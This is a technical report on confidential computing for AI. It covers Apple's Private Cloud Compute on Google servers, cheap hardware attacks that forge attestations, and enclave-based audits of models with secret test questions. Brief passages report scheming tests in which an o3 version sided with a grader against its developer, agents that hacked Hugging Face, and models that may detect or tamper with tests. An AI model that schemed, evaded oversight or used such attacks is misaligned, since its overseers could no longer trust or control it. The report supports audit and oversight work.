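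However, the surrounding code limits how much a network can leak. A score with 100 possible values carries less than seven bits of information, far too little for a picture. A reviewer can verify that limit without understanding the weights. The opacity of the weights therefore only slightly weakens Apple's reply about hidden copies of photographs. It matters much more for the score itself, because outsiders can't tell whether the network judges photographs accurately or favors some over others.

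### Limiting what a program can keep

Husain and Nguyen recommend a rule that the Reference Image software may not compute or keep gradients, model updates or other unnecessary data derived from a photograph. On its own, this rule would be another promise about behavior. Their technical recommendations are more useful. They would give the software only temporary memory, with no permanent storage or outgoing connections unless it needs them and an independent reviewer has examined them. Without storage or connections, the program could still calculate gradients but could not save or send them. Checking its permissions should also be easier than proving that none of its code has a hidden purpose, although the reviewer would still have to trust the operating system that enforces those permissions.

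The paper also considers replacing PCC with several independent organizations that would each develop the same raw photograph and compare results. This might expose a program that altered the picture, but it would not have caught the second server, whose JPEGs were perfect. It would also give more organizations access to the raw photograph.

Developing the picture on the phone would avoid uploading the raw pixels to a server, but the process would have to remain trustworthy even if an attacker controlled the operating system. The phone might eventually solve this problem by publishing the photograph with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation followed an agreed procedure without revealing its inputs. For now, Husain and Nguyen think such proofs take too much computation to be practical for neural networks and image processing.

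## Running PCC on other companies' hardware

PCC's original protections depend heavily on Apple's chips and on Apple's inspection of every server. Since June 2026, Apple has also run part of the service on Google's servers, under the same five requirements. Apple already kept some of its servers in rented buildings, so the bigger change is that other companies now make the hardware and Google operates it.

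### Why Apple went to Google

Apple's latest models use Google's Gemini technology. Apple runs its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and agents that operate software tools, on Google's servers. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, the companies signed a multi-year agreement in January 2026, and Apple is still running its own PCC servers alongside Google's.

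Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, thinks a business problem drove the design. In his view, Google had the models and the computing power, and Apple needed a way to use them without wrecking its reputation for privacy. That may well explain the timing, but we can't judge from it whether the engineering works.

### How the parts fit together

A cloud company usually divides each physical server into several virtual machines. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read all their memory, so customers have to trust whoever controls it.

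A confidential virtual machine removes that ability, because the processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host operating system never hold. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). On its own, TDX protects only what happens on the processor, but most of a large model's computation runs on GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends the protection to GPUs. The mode encrypts the link between processor and GPU, and the links between GPUs when a server has several. The protection covers both the model's weights and the user's prompt.

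A remote party now has two attestations to check, one from Intel's hardware about the virtual machine and one from NVIDIA's about the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted link only after this evidence passes verification.

The two protections do not matter equally, though. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, points out that the virtual machine holds the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and fully controls how the GPU is configured. An attacker who broke into the virtual machine could therefore read a prompt without finding a flaw in NVIDIA's chip.

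Google contributes a security chip called Titan. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, the chip sits next to the flash memory that stores a server's startup code. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe Titan as the root of trust for the startup process and the hardware platform. Titan can therefore supply evidence about the physical server that runs the virtual machine.

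### What Apple added

Any large customer can rent a confidential virtual machine. Apple considers that insufficient, and its head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, explained why at an industry summit in June. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) summarizes the four-level scale he presented:

| Level | What the service offers |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Mainly promises, as in ordinary cloud AI |
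| 1 | A sealed environment that auditors can examine, with measured startup and tamper-resistant logs |
| 2 | Public verification, anonymous sign-in and non-targetability |
| 3 | Defenses against side channels and tampered hardware, with as little trust as possible in the cloud company |

A side channel is an indirect clue, such as timing or a pattern of memory use, from which an attacker can work out a secret without reading it. Apple wrote this scale, so PCC's place on it isn't independent evidence. The scale is still a useful guide to what Apple thinks the rented technology lacks.

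A typical confidential virtual machine uses encryption to keep out the host, the software that runs beneath it, because the host may be hostile. Apple uses encryption too, but it also subjects the host, down to the firmware, to its transparency rules and its ban on privileged access. An attacker would have to get past those rules before watching for side channels from the host.

Patil and Lagar-Cavilla describe this host software as open source. Outsiders would then have the source for a whole layer of the system, which they don't have on Apple's own nodes. They would still need reproducible builds to confirm that a Google server is running that source, and neither company mentioned reproducible builds when announcing the project.

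Apple also requires at least two independent vendors to vouch for any component that could leak user data if an attacker compromised it. For example, if a thief had a 1% chance of stealing each of two vendors' signing keys, and the thefts were unrelated, the chance of stealing both would be 0.01%. The benefit shrinks if one break-in can expose both keys. Apple has not listed the components this rule covers or said which vendors vouch for each.

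The hardware ledger is an append-only list of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. The transparency log lists acceptable software, and the ledger does the same for machines. A secondhand Intel server might have a genuine processor with valid keys, but it wouldn't be on the ledger. InfoQ takes the ledger to mean that Apple tracks every part independently of Google. Apple claims less in its announcement, and doesn't specify who adds machines to the ledger, who can read it, or whether the user's phone checks it or relies on Apple to do so.

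Apple also carried over some of its software design, including the separate process that first reads each request. It lets the shared software that runs the model operate for only a short time before restarting it. The private keys sit in another confidential virtual machine that accepts no outside input, so a malformed request that took over the request-reading process should not reach them.

### What Apple kept

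Apple kept the sole right to approve PCC software, so Google can't deploy a modified version, even one with an urgent security fix, without Apple's approval.

| | Apple's own nodes | PCC on Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves the software? | Apple | Apple |
| Who makes the main security hardware? | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA and Google |
| Who vouches for the hardware? | Apple | At least two independent vendors, for components that could leak user data |
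| Who runs the machines? | Apple, partly in rented buildings | Google |
| How does Apple keep track of them? | Inspection and certificates | An append-only ledger |

This partly answers the complaint that Apple vouches for its own machines. An Apple insider who wanted to pass off a laptop as a Google node would need false evidence from companies that Apple doesn't control.

Apple still has the same power over the software. If it approved a dishonest release, the Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips would all correctly confirm that the server was running it.

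### What was running, and what is still missing

Some of the service was live from the start. On June 8, the day of the announcement, MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that Apple was now relying on Google's servers for some requests, and NVIDIA described its GPUs as "now used" for PCC. But Apple said the Google servers would move gradually toward the full set of protections over a summer preview, and it didn't say which protections were missing at launch. The five requirements were therefore still a goal for these servers, and a user whose request went to one in June couldn't tell how fully it met them.

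A permission prompt that appeared in July makes it less clear whether some Apple features that use Google Cloud run on PCC. MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reports that the prompt covers tools such as shape generation in Apple's office apps. It tells users that their prompt or image will go to Google Cloud, and that Google is not allowed to train models on the data or keep it long term. The article treats these features as part of PCC. If they are, the restriction on training is odd, because Google shouldn't have any readable data to train on. The prompt alone doesn't show whether Apple added the restriction for reassurance or whether these features use an ordinary Google service with contractual limits.

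Apple promised to update its Security Guide and publish details of the research program for the Google servers later in 2026. Neither seems to have appeared by early December. Apple's latest SOC 3 report doesn't help either, since its period ended in April. For now, the public evidence about PCC on Google Cloud is mostly statements by the companies that built it. Apple has committed to giving researchers the same depth of access as on its own chips, but until they have it, they can't test the two-vendor rule or the ledger.

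### How Google and Meta handle the same problem

Google and Meta run similar services of their own, and both have published outside security reviews.

Google's Private AI Compute handles requests from devices such as Pixel phones. Its models run on Google's own AI chips (TPUs), while other servers in the chain use enclaves in ordinary processors. Google says its hardened TPU platform allows no administrative access to the workloads. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), reports a review that took the security firm NCC Group 100 person-days. The review did not cover the AMD platform that provides some of the enclaves.

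Google itself keeps the ledger of approved software. At the time of the review, it published only hashes of the server programs but planned to let outside experts inspect more of the programs and the attestation evidence later. Apple already publishes its binaries, though sometimes late.

Anderson and colleagues found strong protection against a rogue employee but none against Google acting as a whole. A central system called Borg Prime issues the tokens that Google's servers use to identify one another. If Google issued fraudulent tokens, a modified server could copy users' data. The reviewers consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware could add a hidden way to extract the data. Mathematical methods could in theory compute on data without decrypting it, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks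 those methods can handle.

Google has also begun to move away from a service that retains nothing. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory layer that works across a user's devices.

Meta (2025) designed Private Processing to summarize WhatsApp messages and suggest replies without letting Meta or WhatsApp read the messages. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Unlike Apple and Google, Meta has an outside company, Cloudflare, maintain its transparency log. The log lists the software images as well as hashes of the instructions given to the models.

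Two firms reviewed Meta's code before launch. One of them, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on its review and reported 21 findings, 16 of which Meta fixed (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, 2025). One flaw would have let an attacker keep using an old software image with known vulnerabilities, because the system didn't check that the proof from the log was recent.

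Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on its review, according to its project page, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). The firm's account, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), lists 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one case, the virtual machine loaded some settings after the hardware took its measurement. A malicious insider could have used those settings to run extra code, and the attestation would still have looked correct. The flaw in Apple's darwin-init involved a similar gap, which suggests that unmeasured files are a recurring weakness in these systems.

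Another flaw was that Meta's attestations didn't show when the server had made them. An attacker who compromised one enclave once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta now ties each attestation to a single connection. Of the 28 issues, Meta fully resolved 16 before launch, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

| | PCC on Google Cloud | Google's Private AI Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
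| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the software? | Apple | Google | Meta |
| Who runs the machines? | Google | Google | Meta |
| Who keeps the software log? | Apple | Google | Cloudflare |
| Who has published a review of the code? | Nobody so far | NCC Group | NCC Group and Trail of Bits |

Meta has the better arrangement for the log and the most outside review. Only Apple separates the author of the software from the operator of the machines. None of the three offers fully reproducible builds. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress toward them but still had difficulty completing them.

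### Breaking the hardware for under $1,000

Confidential virtual machines are supposed to protect data even from the people who run the server. In 2025 researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that let anyone who can open the machine undermine this protection. In each attack, the attacker places a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and the memory.

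The equipment is cheap. KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the board costs less than 50 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the threat to DDR5, the type in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they built their equipment for less than $1,000, partly from secondhand parts. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attack also required control over the server's operating system.

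All this is possible because of a trade-off in the memory encryption. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers encrypted the same data differently each time, but could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, the server chips encrypt the same data the same way each time it is written to the same location. An observer can't read the memory directly but can see when encrypted values repeat and, with enough repetitions, work out secrets.

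Such attacks harm attestation more than they harm any single user's data. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated server and could then sign false attestations for a computer with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting another computer's GPU attestation as their own. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that NVIDIA's scheme relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, so breaking the processor's attestation also breaks the GPU's. An attacker who opens one server can therefore deceive people about many others.

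The chip makers don't plan to fix this in existing products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that the technology isn't meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states the same position and rules out mitigations. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings, according to CyberInsider. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says an update can't change the encryption on current processors. Neither Apple nor Google named the Intel generation when they announced PCC on Google Cloud, but any of the listed generations would be vulnerable.

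The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. But attacks don't always require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers obtained the root attestation secret of an older AMD server chip through software alone.

### Which of Apple's measures would help

Chuang and colleagues recommend two defenses. Users can require proof that a server is in a secure data center, or they can accept only particular processors known to be in one. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops the first defense, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that a known organization, as well as the chip maker, endorse each machine.

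Apple's ledger resembles the stricter option, a list of particular machines. If someone bought a server, extracted its key at home and forged an attestation, the forgery should fail because the key would belong to a machine that isn't on the ledger. This protection depends on the phone or Apple checking the ledger before any data goes to the server. Meta has adopted a similar measure and publishes the identities of its authorized hosts in external logs. Bakos Lang and colleagues had judged hardware attacks on Meta's system infeasible only if the logs included device identities. They also assumed such attacks would need custom tools and advanced skills. TEE.fail, published two months later, weakened the assumption about tools and skills but not the case for listing the devices.

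The two-vendor rule should also stop a forger who has only an Intel key, as long as both statements have to describe the same physical machine. Otherwise, the forger could borrow the second statement from another machine, as happened with the GPU attestation. Apple hasn't yet explained how it ties the statements together.

Apple's control over the host makes the attack harder to carry out on a working PCC server. Chuang and colleagues had to modify the operating system, and on a PCC server that change ought to show up in the measurements of the host. If the attack succeeds, non-targetability limits the damage, since an intruder on one server would get requests from arbitrary users rather than from chosen targets.

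None of this stops someone with enough time and physical access to a listed server. The machine is on the ledger and its software is approved, so an attacker using a key taken from it could be very hard to distinguish from the real server. Moving the keys to a separate virtual machine offers little protection if that machine's memory uses the same encryption. Frequent software restarts reduce how much data is present at any moment, but an interposer could still capture data as it passes.

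The two-vendor rule is also weakest against Google itself. Google makes Titan, so Titan's evidence can't count for much if Google is the suspect. That leaves Intel and NVIDIA, and TEE.fail undermined both companies' attestations using physical access to the servers, which Google has. The two vendors may therefore not be independent safeguards against the operator, even if they are against a thief.

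A government could try to use that position. Sandhu asked what would happen if Google had to comply with an official request that Apple would have fought. Google has no readable copies of users' requests to hand over, and it can't approve new software. An order to give agents physical access to a server would be more dangerous. KU Leuven warns that state surveillance or data center maintenance staff could provide such access, and that the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace.

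The remaining defense is the physical security of Google's buildings. *TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded data centers resist these attacks better, because someone has to install the device by hand. Apple adds a tamper switch to its own nodes and compares images of their circuit boards. Its announcement mentions neither measure for the Google servers, and nobody has published an audit of how Google guards them.

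## What model audits require, and trials of running them in enclaves

A phone uses a PCC node only to answer its requests, but a regulator may need to do several things with a frontier model, some of them much harder than others to do inside an enclave. Since 2024, three projects have tried the easiest, which is putting test questions to a model without revealing the model to the questions' owner or the questions to the model's owner. The latest used a small commercial Google model.

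### What an auditor may need to do

In the most basic kind of audit, the auditor asks the model questions and reads its answers, which requires only black-box access. For example, an auditor could send a thousand requests for help with a weapon and count the refusals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system and works regardless of how the system is built.

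A model that refuses a thousand test prompts might still comply with an odd phrasing that the auditor never thought of. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues for white-box access, which includes the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it runs. An auditor with this access can use gradients to search for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards. The auditor can also study the activations, which might show that the model has recognized that it is being tested. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, could show whether a refusal hides an ability that someone who stole the weights could easily restore.

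Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An enclave helps little here, because the usual worry is that such records are incomplete, and a valid hash doesn't show that a file is complete.

More recent proposals would extend audits further back into training. Apollo Research tests models for "scheming", which means pursuing aims they conceal from their developer. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo expects signs of scheming to appear partway through training and then disappear before release, so it wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of the model too. Apollo has already done this with a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences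 40% of the time and a late version did so 87% of the time, an increase that an audit of either version alone would have missed.

Finally, a regulator has to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Zero-knowledge proofs could show this without revealing the weights, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. Attestation is much faster, but it requires the machines serving the public to be able to attest to the hash of their weights.

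### What the law provides

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through experts it appoints. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention enclaves, but they could count as a technical means of access. According to MINT Research, companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

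Illinois has taken a different approach with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an annual independent audit and publish a summary. These are compliance audits, so an auditor may be able to do much of the work with documents and interviews, without running the model.

Some proposals in the US Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could test a model without taking a copy of it. But their test questions would then be on the company's computers, so the evaluators would still need a way to hide them from the company.

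Carly Tryens of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, complains that rules of this kind require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. This leaves a lot to negotiation. After OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, for instance, three outside reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not investigate how the behavior had arisen in training, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded it.

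### The 2024 trial with stand-ins

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing ways of testing proprietary models protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. This matters because test questions can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite one study that found strong signs of contamination in roughly half of 31 models, and another that found contamination inflated scores more for larger models. They know of no outside evaluator who has ever received a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

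OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on data its owners won't share, tried an alternative in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial. Both sides used public stand-ins for their secret material. Anthropic replaced its own models with GPT-2, a 2019 model whose largest version has about 1.5 billion weights, and the institute replaced its tests with five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. The enclave consisted of an AMD confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

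Each side first shared a mock version of its asset, with the right format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real assets. Both organizations then reviewed and approved the program. The enclave ran it on the real assets, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The trial used only five rows of data, so it couldn't show how long a real test would take to compute. Agreement would probably take longer too, because real test code is longer and both sides would have more to lose.

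In the trial, the institute could see the model's full architecture, meaning the arrangement of its calculations. This did no harm with GPT-2, but developers treat the architecture of a frontier model as a trade secret.

### An audit without a GPU

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype around Llama-3.1-8B and ran it in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. To fit the model into the enclave's memory, they compressed it to about 4 bits per weight instead of the usual 16. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, XSum for summarizing news, and ToxicChat for harmful or offensive answers. Their protocol is meant to protect both sides' secrets, but the prototype contained none because the model and benchmarks were all public.

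They compared the enclave with an ordinary cloud machine and with a GPU running the uncompressed model:

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4 processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

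The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. It doubled the cost, mainly because the host needs some of the processor cores, so the team had to rent a machine twice as large. The lack of a GPU added far more to both time and cost. At the paper's own prices, inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary machine. At the speeds in the table, a test with 10,000 questions and 300-token answers would take about 19 days in the enclave and about four hours on the GPU.

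The compressed model did worse on MMLU than the full one, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A regulator who tested the compressed copy would therefore be testing a slightly different model from the one on sale. In the paper's design, an enclave can compress the model itself and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. The statement proves that the copy was made from the original, but not that it behaves the same way.

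The samples were also small. The toxicity rates for the enclave and the GPU correspond to 12 and 13 answers out of 500, too few to show whether compression affects safety. On MMLU, 500 questions leave a margin of error of about plus or minus four points. The same compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% in three processor setups, so it would have passed a legal threshold of 50% in two of them and failed in the third. The researchers attribute the variation to randomness in how the model chose its words.

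Schnabl and colleagues point out that users might still reconstruct parts of an audited model from its answers. They also considered running the same audit on several vendors' enclaves, so that readers could rely on whichever vendor they trusted. This makes the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model's weights and the audit questions.

### Real secrets on both sides

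In July and August 2026, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that they kept from Google. This time both the weights and the questions were real secrets. The model was the fastest and cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family, which Google had released the year before.

AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute wrote its own prompts to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Because the institute is a government body, this trial came closer to a regulator audit than the earlier ones, but it depended on Google's agreement.

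The model ran in a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud, with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU. Google doesn't publish the model's size, but the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 80 billion weights at one byte each, or 40 billion at two. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at under 5%, a figure they took from measurements NVIDIA published in 2023, not from the trial.

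Only AVERI could decrypt the answers to its prompts. It graded them and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, so the public learned something about the method but nothing about how safe the model is. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models.

### Approving code that nobody may read

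Both sides in an enclave audit have to know what software will handle their secrets. This was simple for GPT-2, since all the code was public. But Google's code for running Gemini is itself secret, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading methods.

Trask and colleagues observe that even a secret program consists of small, ordinary operations. Adding two lists of numbers, for example, reveals nothing secret and can't send data anywhere. Each side can therefore black out the sensitive parts of its code, and a program called syft-restrict checks that those parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list would include multiplying matrices but not opening a network connection. The other side then reviews the visible code and approves the whole program without learning the exact calculation.

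The list prevents hidden code from sending data out directly, but that code can still influence the results. For example, a test program with access to the weights could disguise small pieces of them as scores. So both sides also have to agree on who receives the output and how much it can contain.

In the trial, the team could not apply the method to all of Google's code. Gemini relied on proprietary operations that weren't in any open library, and replacing them would have been too much work for the project. AVERI knew this and accepted it. There were two other gaps:

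- Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the measurements to expect, but outsiders can't reproduce individual builds, because the build process uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) overstate the protection when they write on Google DeepMind's behalf, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." AVERI still had to trust Google in several places, because Google supplied the cloud, the verification service and some unread code that handled the prompts. The arrangement did protect AVERI much better than Google's ordinary online service would have.

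The technical report also says a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to break an enclave's guarantees. The TEE.fail attack had already shown that someone with physical access to an Intel server can break them alone.

### How a developer would guard its weights

In the Gemini trial, Google's weights never left Google's own cloud. A developer would want stronger protection before sending its weights to a machine controlled by a regulator or another company. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the frontier developer Anthropic, sets out design principles for such protection but does not describe a system in operation.

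In this design, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the enclave, and a separate key server holds the key. The server releases the key only to an enclave whose attestation describes an approved program, called a loader, which then decrypts the weights and runs the model. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a similar arrangement for companies that want to run proprietary models on its hardware, so the basic method is already available to them.

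The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key server runs. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could rewrite the access rules and decrypt the weights. Running the server on the developer's own machine avoids that risk, as long as the developer can build it securely and get the attestation checks right. The strictest option is to run the key server inside an enclave too. The research organization RAND recommends a version of this for models so dangerous that a hostile state might try to steal them.

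The paper also suggests keeping the key server offline when it isn't needed. This would suit an audit, which runs at an agreed time and then ends. The developer must withdraw approval from old loaders once someone finds a flaw in them. Otherwise a thief could start a flawed version, receive the key, and use the flaw to access the weights.

The loader contains no secrets, so everyone involved can read its source code. The paper suggests reproducible builds as one way to confirm that the finished program matches that code. Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds for PCC, but a developer in Anthropic's position has its own reason to want them, since they would help it check the loader before sending its model to someone else's enclave.

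The design treats the model's architecture as encrypted data that the loader receives along with the weights. In principle, this means nobody has to approve code they haven't read. The Gemini trial suggests that the design would be hard to implement in practice, because some of Google's secrets were in the software that ran the model.

### Protection for one side only

A system that protects a developer's weights doesn't necessarily protect an auditor's questions. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company's design for hosting proprietary models should stop the operator's administrators from reading the weights, but it does not protect against a malicious system image from the model provider or an application that records the prompts. A bank that rents a model may trust the provider on both points, but an auditor can't, because the provider is the company being audited.

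Other products are designed to protect the customer's data. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service designed to hide prompts and answers from the cloud company, the model's supplier and Cohere itself. An audit needs both kinds of protection at once, and the software that provides one must not weaken the other.

Developers may build much of this for their own reasons. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that if the weights are readable only inside the protected hardware, a thief has to defeat the same defenses that guard users' requests. A regulator could benefit from these defenses, although a developer's security team would have no particular reason to extend them to the regulator's questions.

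### From one GPU to a frontier model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes. It would need at least 13 GPUs of the kind used in the Gemini trial, not counting memory for its intermediate results. A typical server has eight GPUs, so an audit would have to protect the connections between servers as well as the chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left connections between AI chips out of their design.

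The lack of support for multiple GPUs in confidential computing looks solvable. Schnabl and colleagues listed this as a limit in 2025, but NVIDIA's newer chips can encrypt the links between GPUs in a server. Google says the servers in its Private AI Compute system attest to one another and encrypt the traffic between them. Nobody has reported using such a cluster for an audit in which the two sides distrust each other, and Trask and colleagues name this as their next step. A cluster may also leak information in new ways. The 2024 report warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of a proprietary model.

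The kind of test would also have to change. In the live trials, an evaluator sent in prompts and collected the answers. To find out whether an agent can break into a computer network, an evaluator has to give it tools, target machines and perhaps hours of running time. All of that would have to be inside the protected boundary, and both sides would have to review each added component.

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would also help contain a model that tried to tamper with its test environment, because the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That would require continuous checks, but their own design measures each layer of software only as it loads.

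None of the trials gave an auditor white-box access to a secret model. In principle, an evaluator could submit a program that reads the activations inside the enclave and releases only a score. Writing that program would require some knowledge of the architecture, which the developer wants to hide. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggested a software tool called NNsight as a possible solution but had not tried it. Fine-tuning has had even less attention. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude it from their design, along with research on a model's internal workings.

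Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, not the hardware, were the main bottleneck in 2026, as in 2024, so more computing power won't help with the slowest part. They hope that standard procedures will eventually make verifying an enclave as easy as checking a browser's lock icon to see that a website is secure. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' assets, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

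Keeping the test questions secret also doesn't stop a developer from choosing which model to submit. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard. A developer could similarly run an enclave audit on many versions and publicize only the best result, unless every run were recorded.

The technical report on the Gemini trial describes no check that the tested weights were the ones used in Google's public service. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave that serves the public checks this by comparing the hash of its weights with the hash from the audit, and shuts down if they differ. To use this protocol, Google would have to run its public Gemini service in attested enclaves, which is a far bigger commitment than setting aside one GPU for a test.

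## PCC features that could carry over to an audit

Each enclave trial protected its secrets for a single session. PCC checks a server before every request, using lasting records of approved software and machines. An audit could reuse much of this system, but nobody has reported building one from PCC's components, so the following example is hypothetical.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator has 10,000 secret questions, 500 in each of 20 categories, for a developer's model with one trillion parameters. A cloud company runs the server. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs separates the roles of model owner, data owner and service provider. In this audit, the developer is the model owner, the regulator is the data owner, and the cloud company is the service provider.

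1. The developer and the regulator agree on an audit program that loads the model, asks the questions, grades the answers and outputs 20 scores. Each side builds the program from the same source code and confirms that it gets the same measurement. They enter this measurement in a public log.
2. The developer logs a hash of the weights. The regulator logs a hash of the questions combined with a secret random number.
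3. The server starts the program, creates a pair of encryption keys and produces an attestation. The attestation includes a new random number from each side, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as current.
4. The developer checks the attestation, sends the encrypted weights and releases their key to that server. The program hashes the decrypted weights and stops if the result differs from the logged hash.
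5. The regulator checks the attestation and a signed confirmation that the weights match. Only then does it send the questions, encrypted to the same server.
6. The program runs the test. The server signs the scores together with the hashes of the program, weights and questions, and the signed result goes into the log.
7. The server destroys its keys and restarts.

The hashes in step 2 stop the developer from retraining the model after learning something about the questions, and stop the regulator from substituting harder questions after seeing a good score. Without the secret random number, a developer who suspected that the regulator was using a public benchmark could check by hashing that benchmark and comparing the result with the log.

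Both sides check the attestation themselves. Trask and colleagues require this in their design so that no participant has to trust another's verdict or a central verification service, but their Gemini trial did not meet the requirement.

The measurement also has to cover the program's settings, since a setting could turn off a check. According to MIRI fellow Gloria Z, Tinfoil's measurement covers a configuration file and a small program that runs first, enforces the file's requirements and collects attestations from the GPUs.

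Releasing only scores limits what can leak. A score between 0 and 500 carries about 9 bits, so all 20 scores fit in 23 bytes. If the regulator had to grade the answers itself, the server would have to send it all 10,000. At 300 tokens each and roughly four bytes per token, the answers would take up about 12 megabytes, roughly 500,000 times as much as the scores. Many safety tests need this kind of grading, so the regulator and developer would have to agree on how much output to let the server release.

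### How large the machine must be

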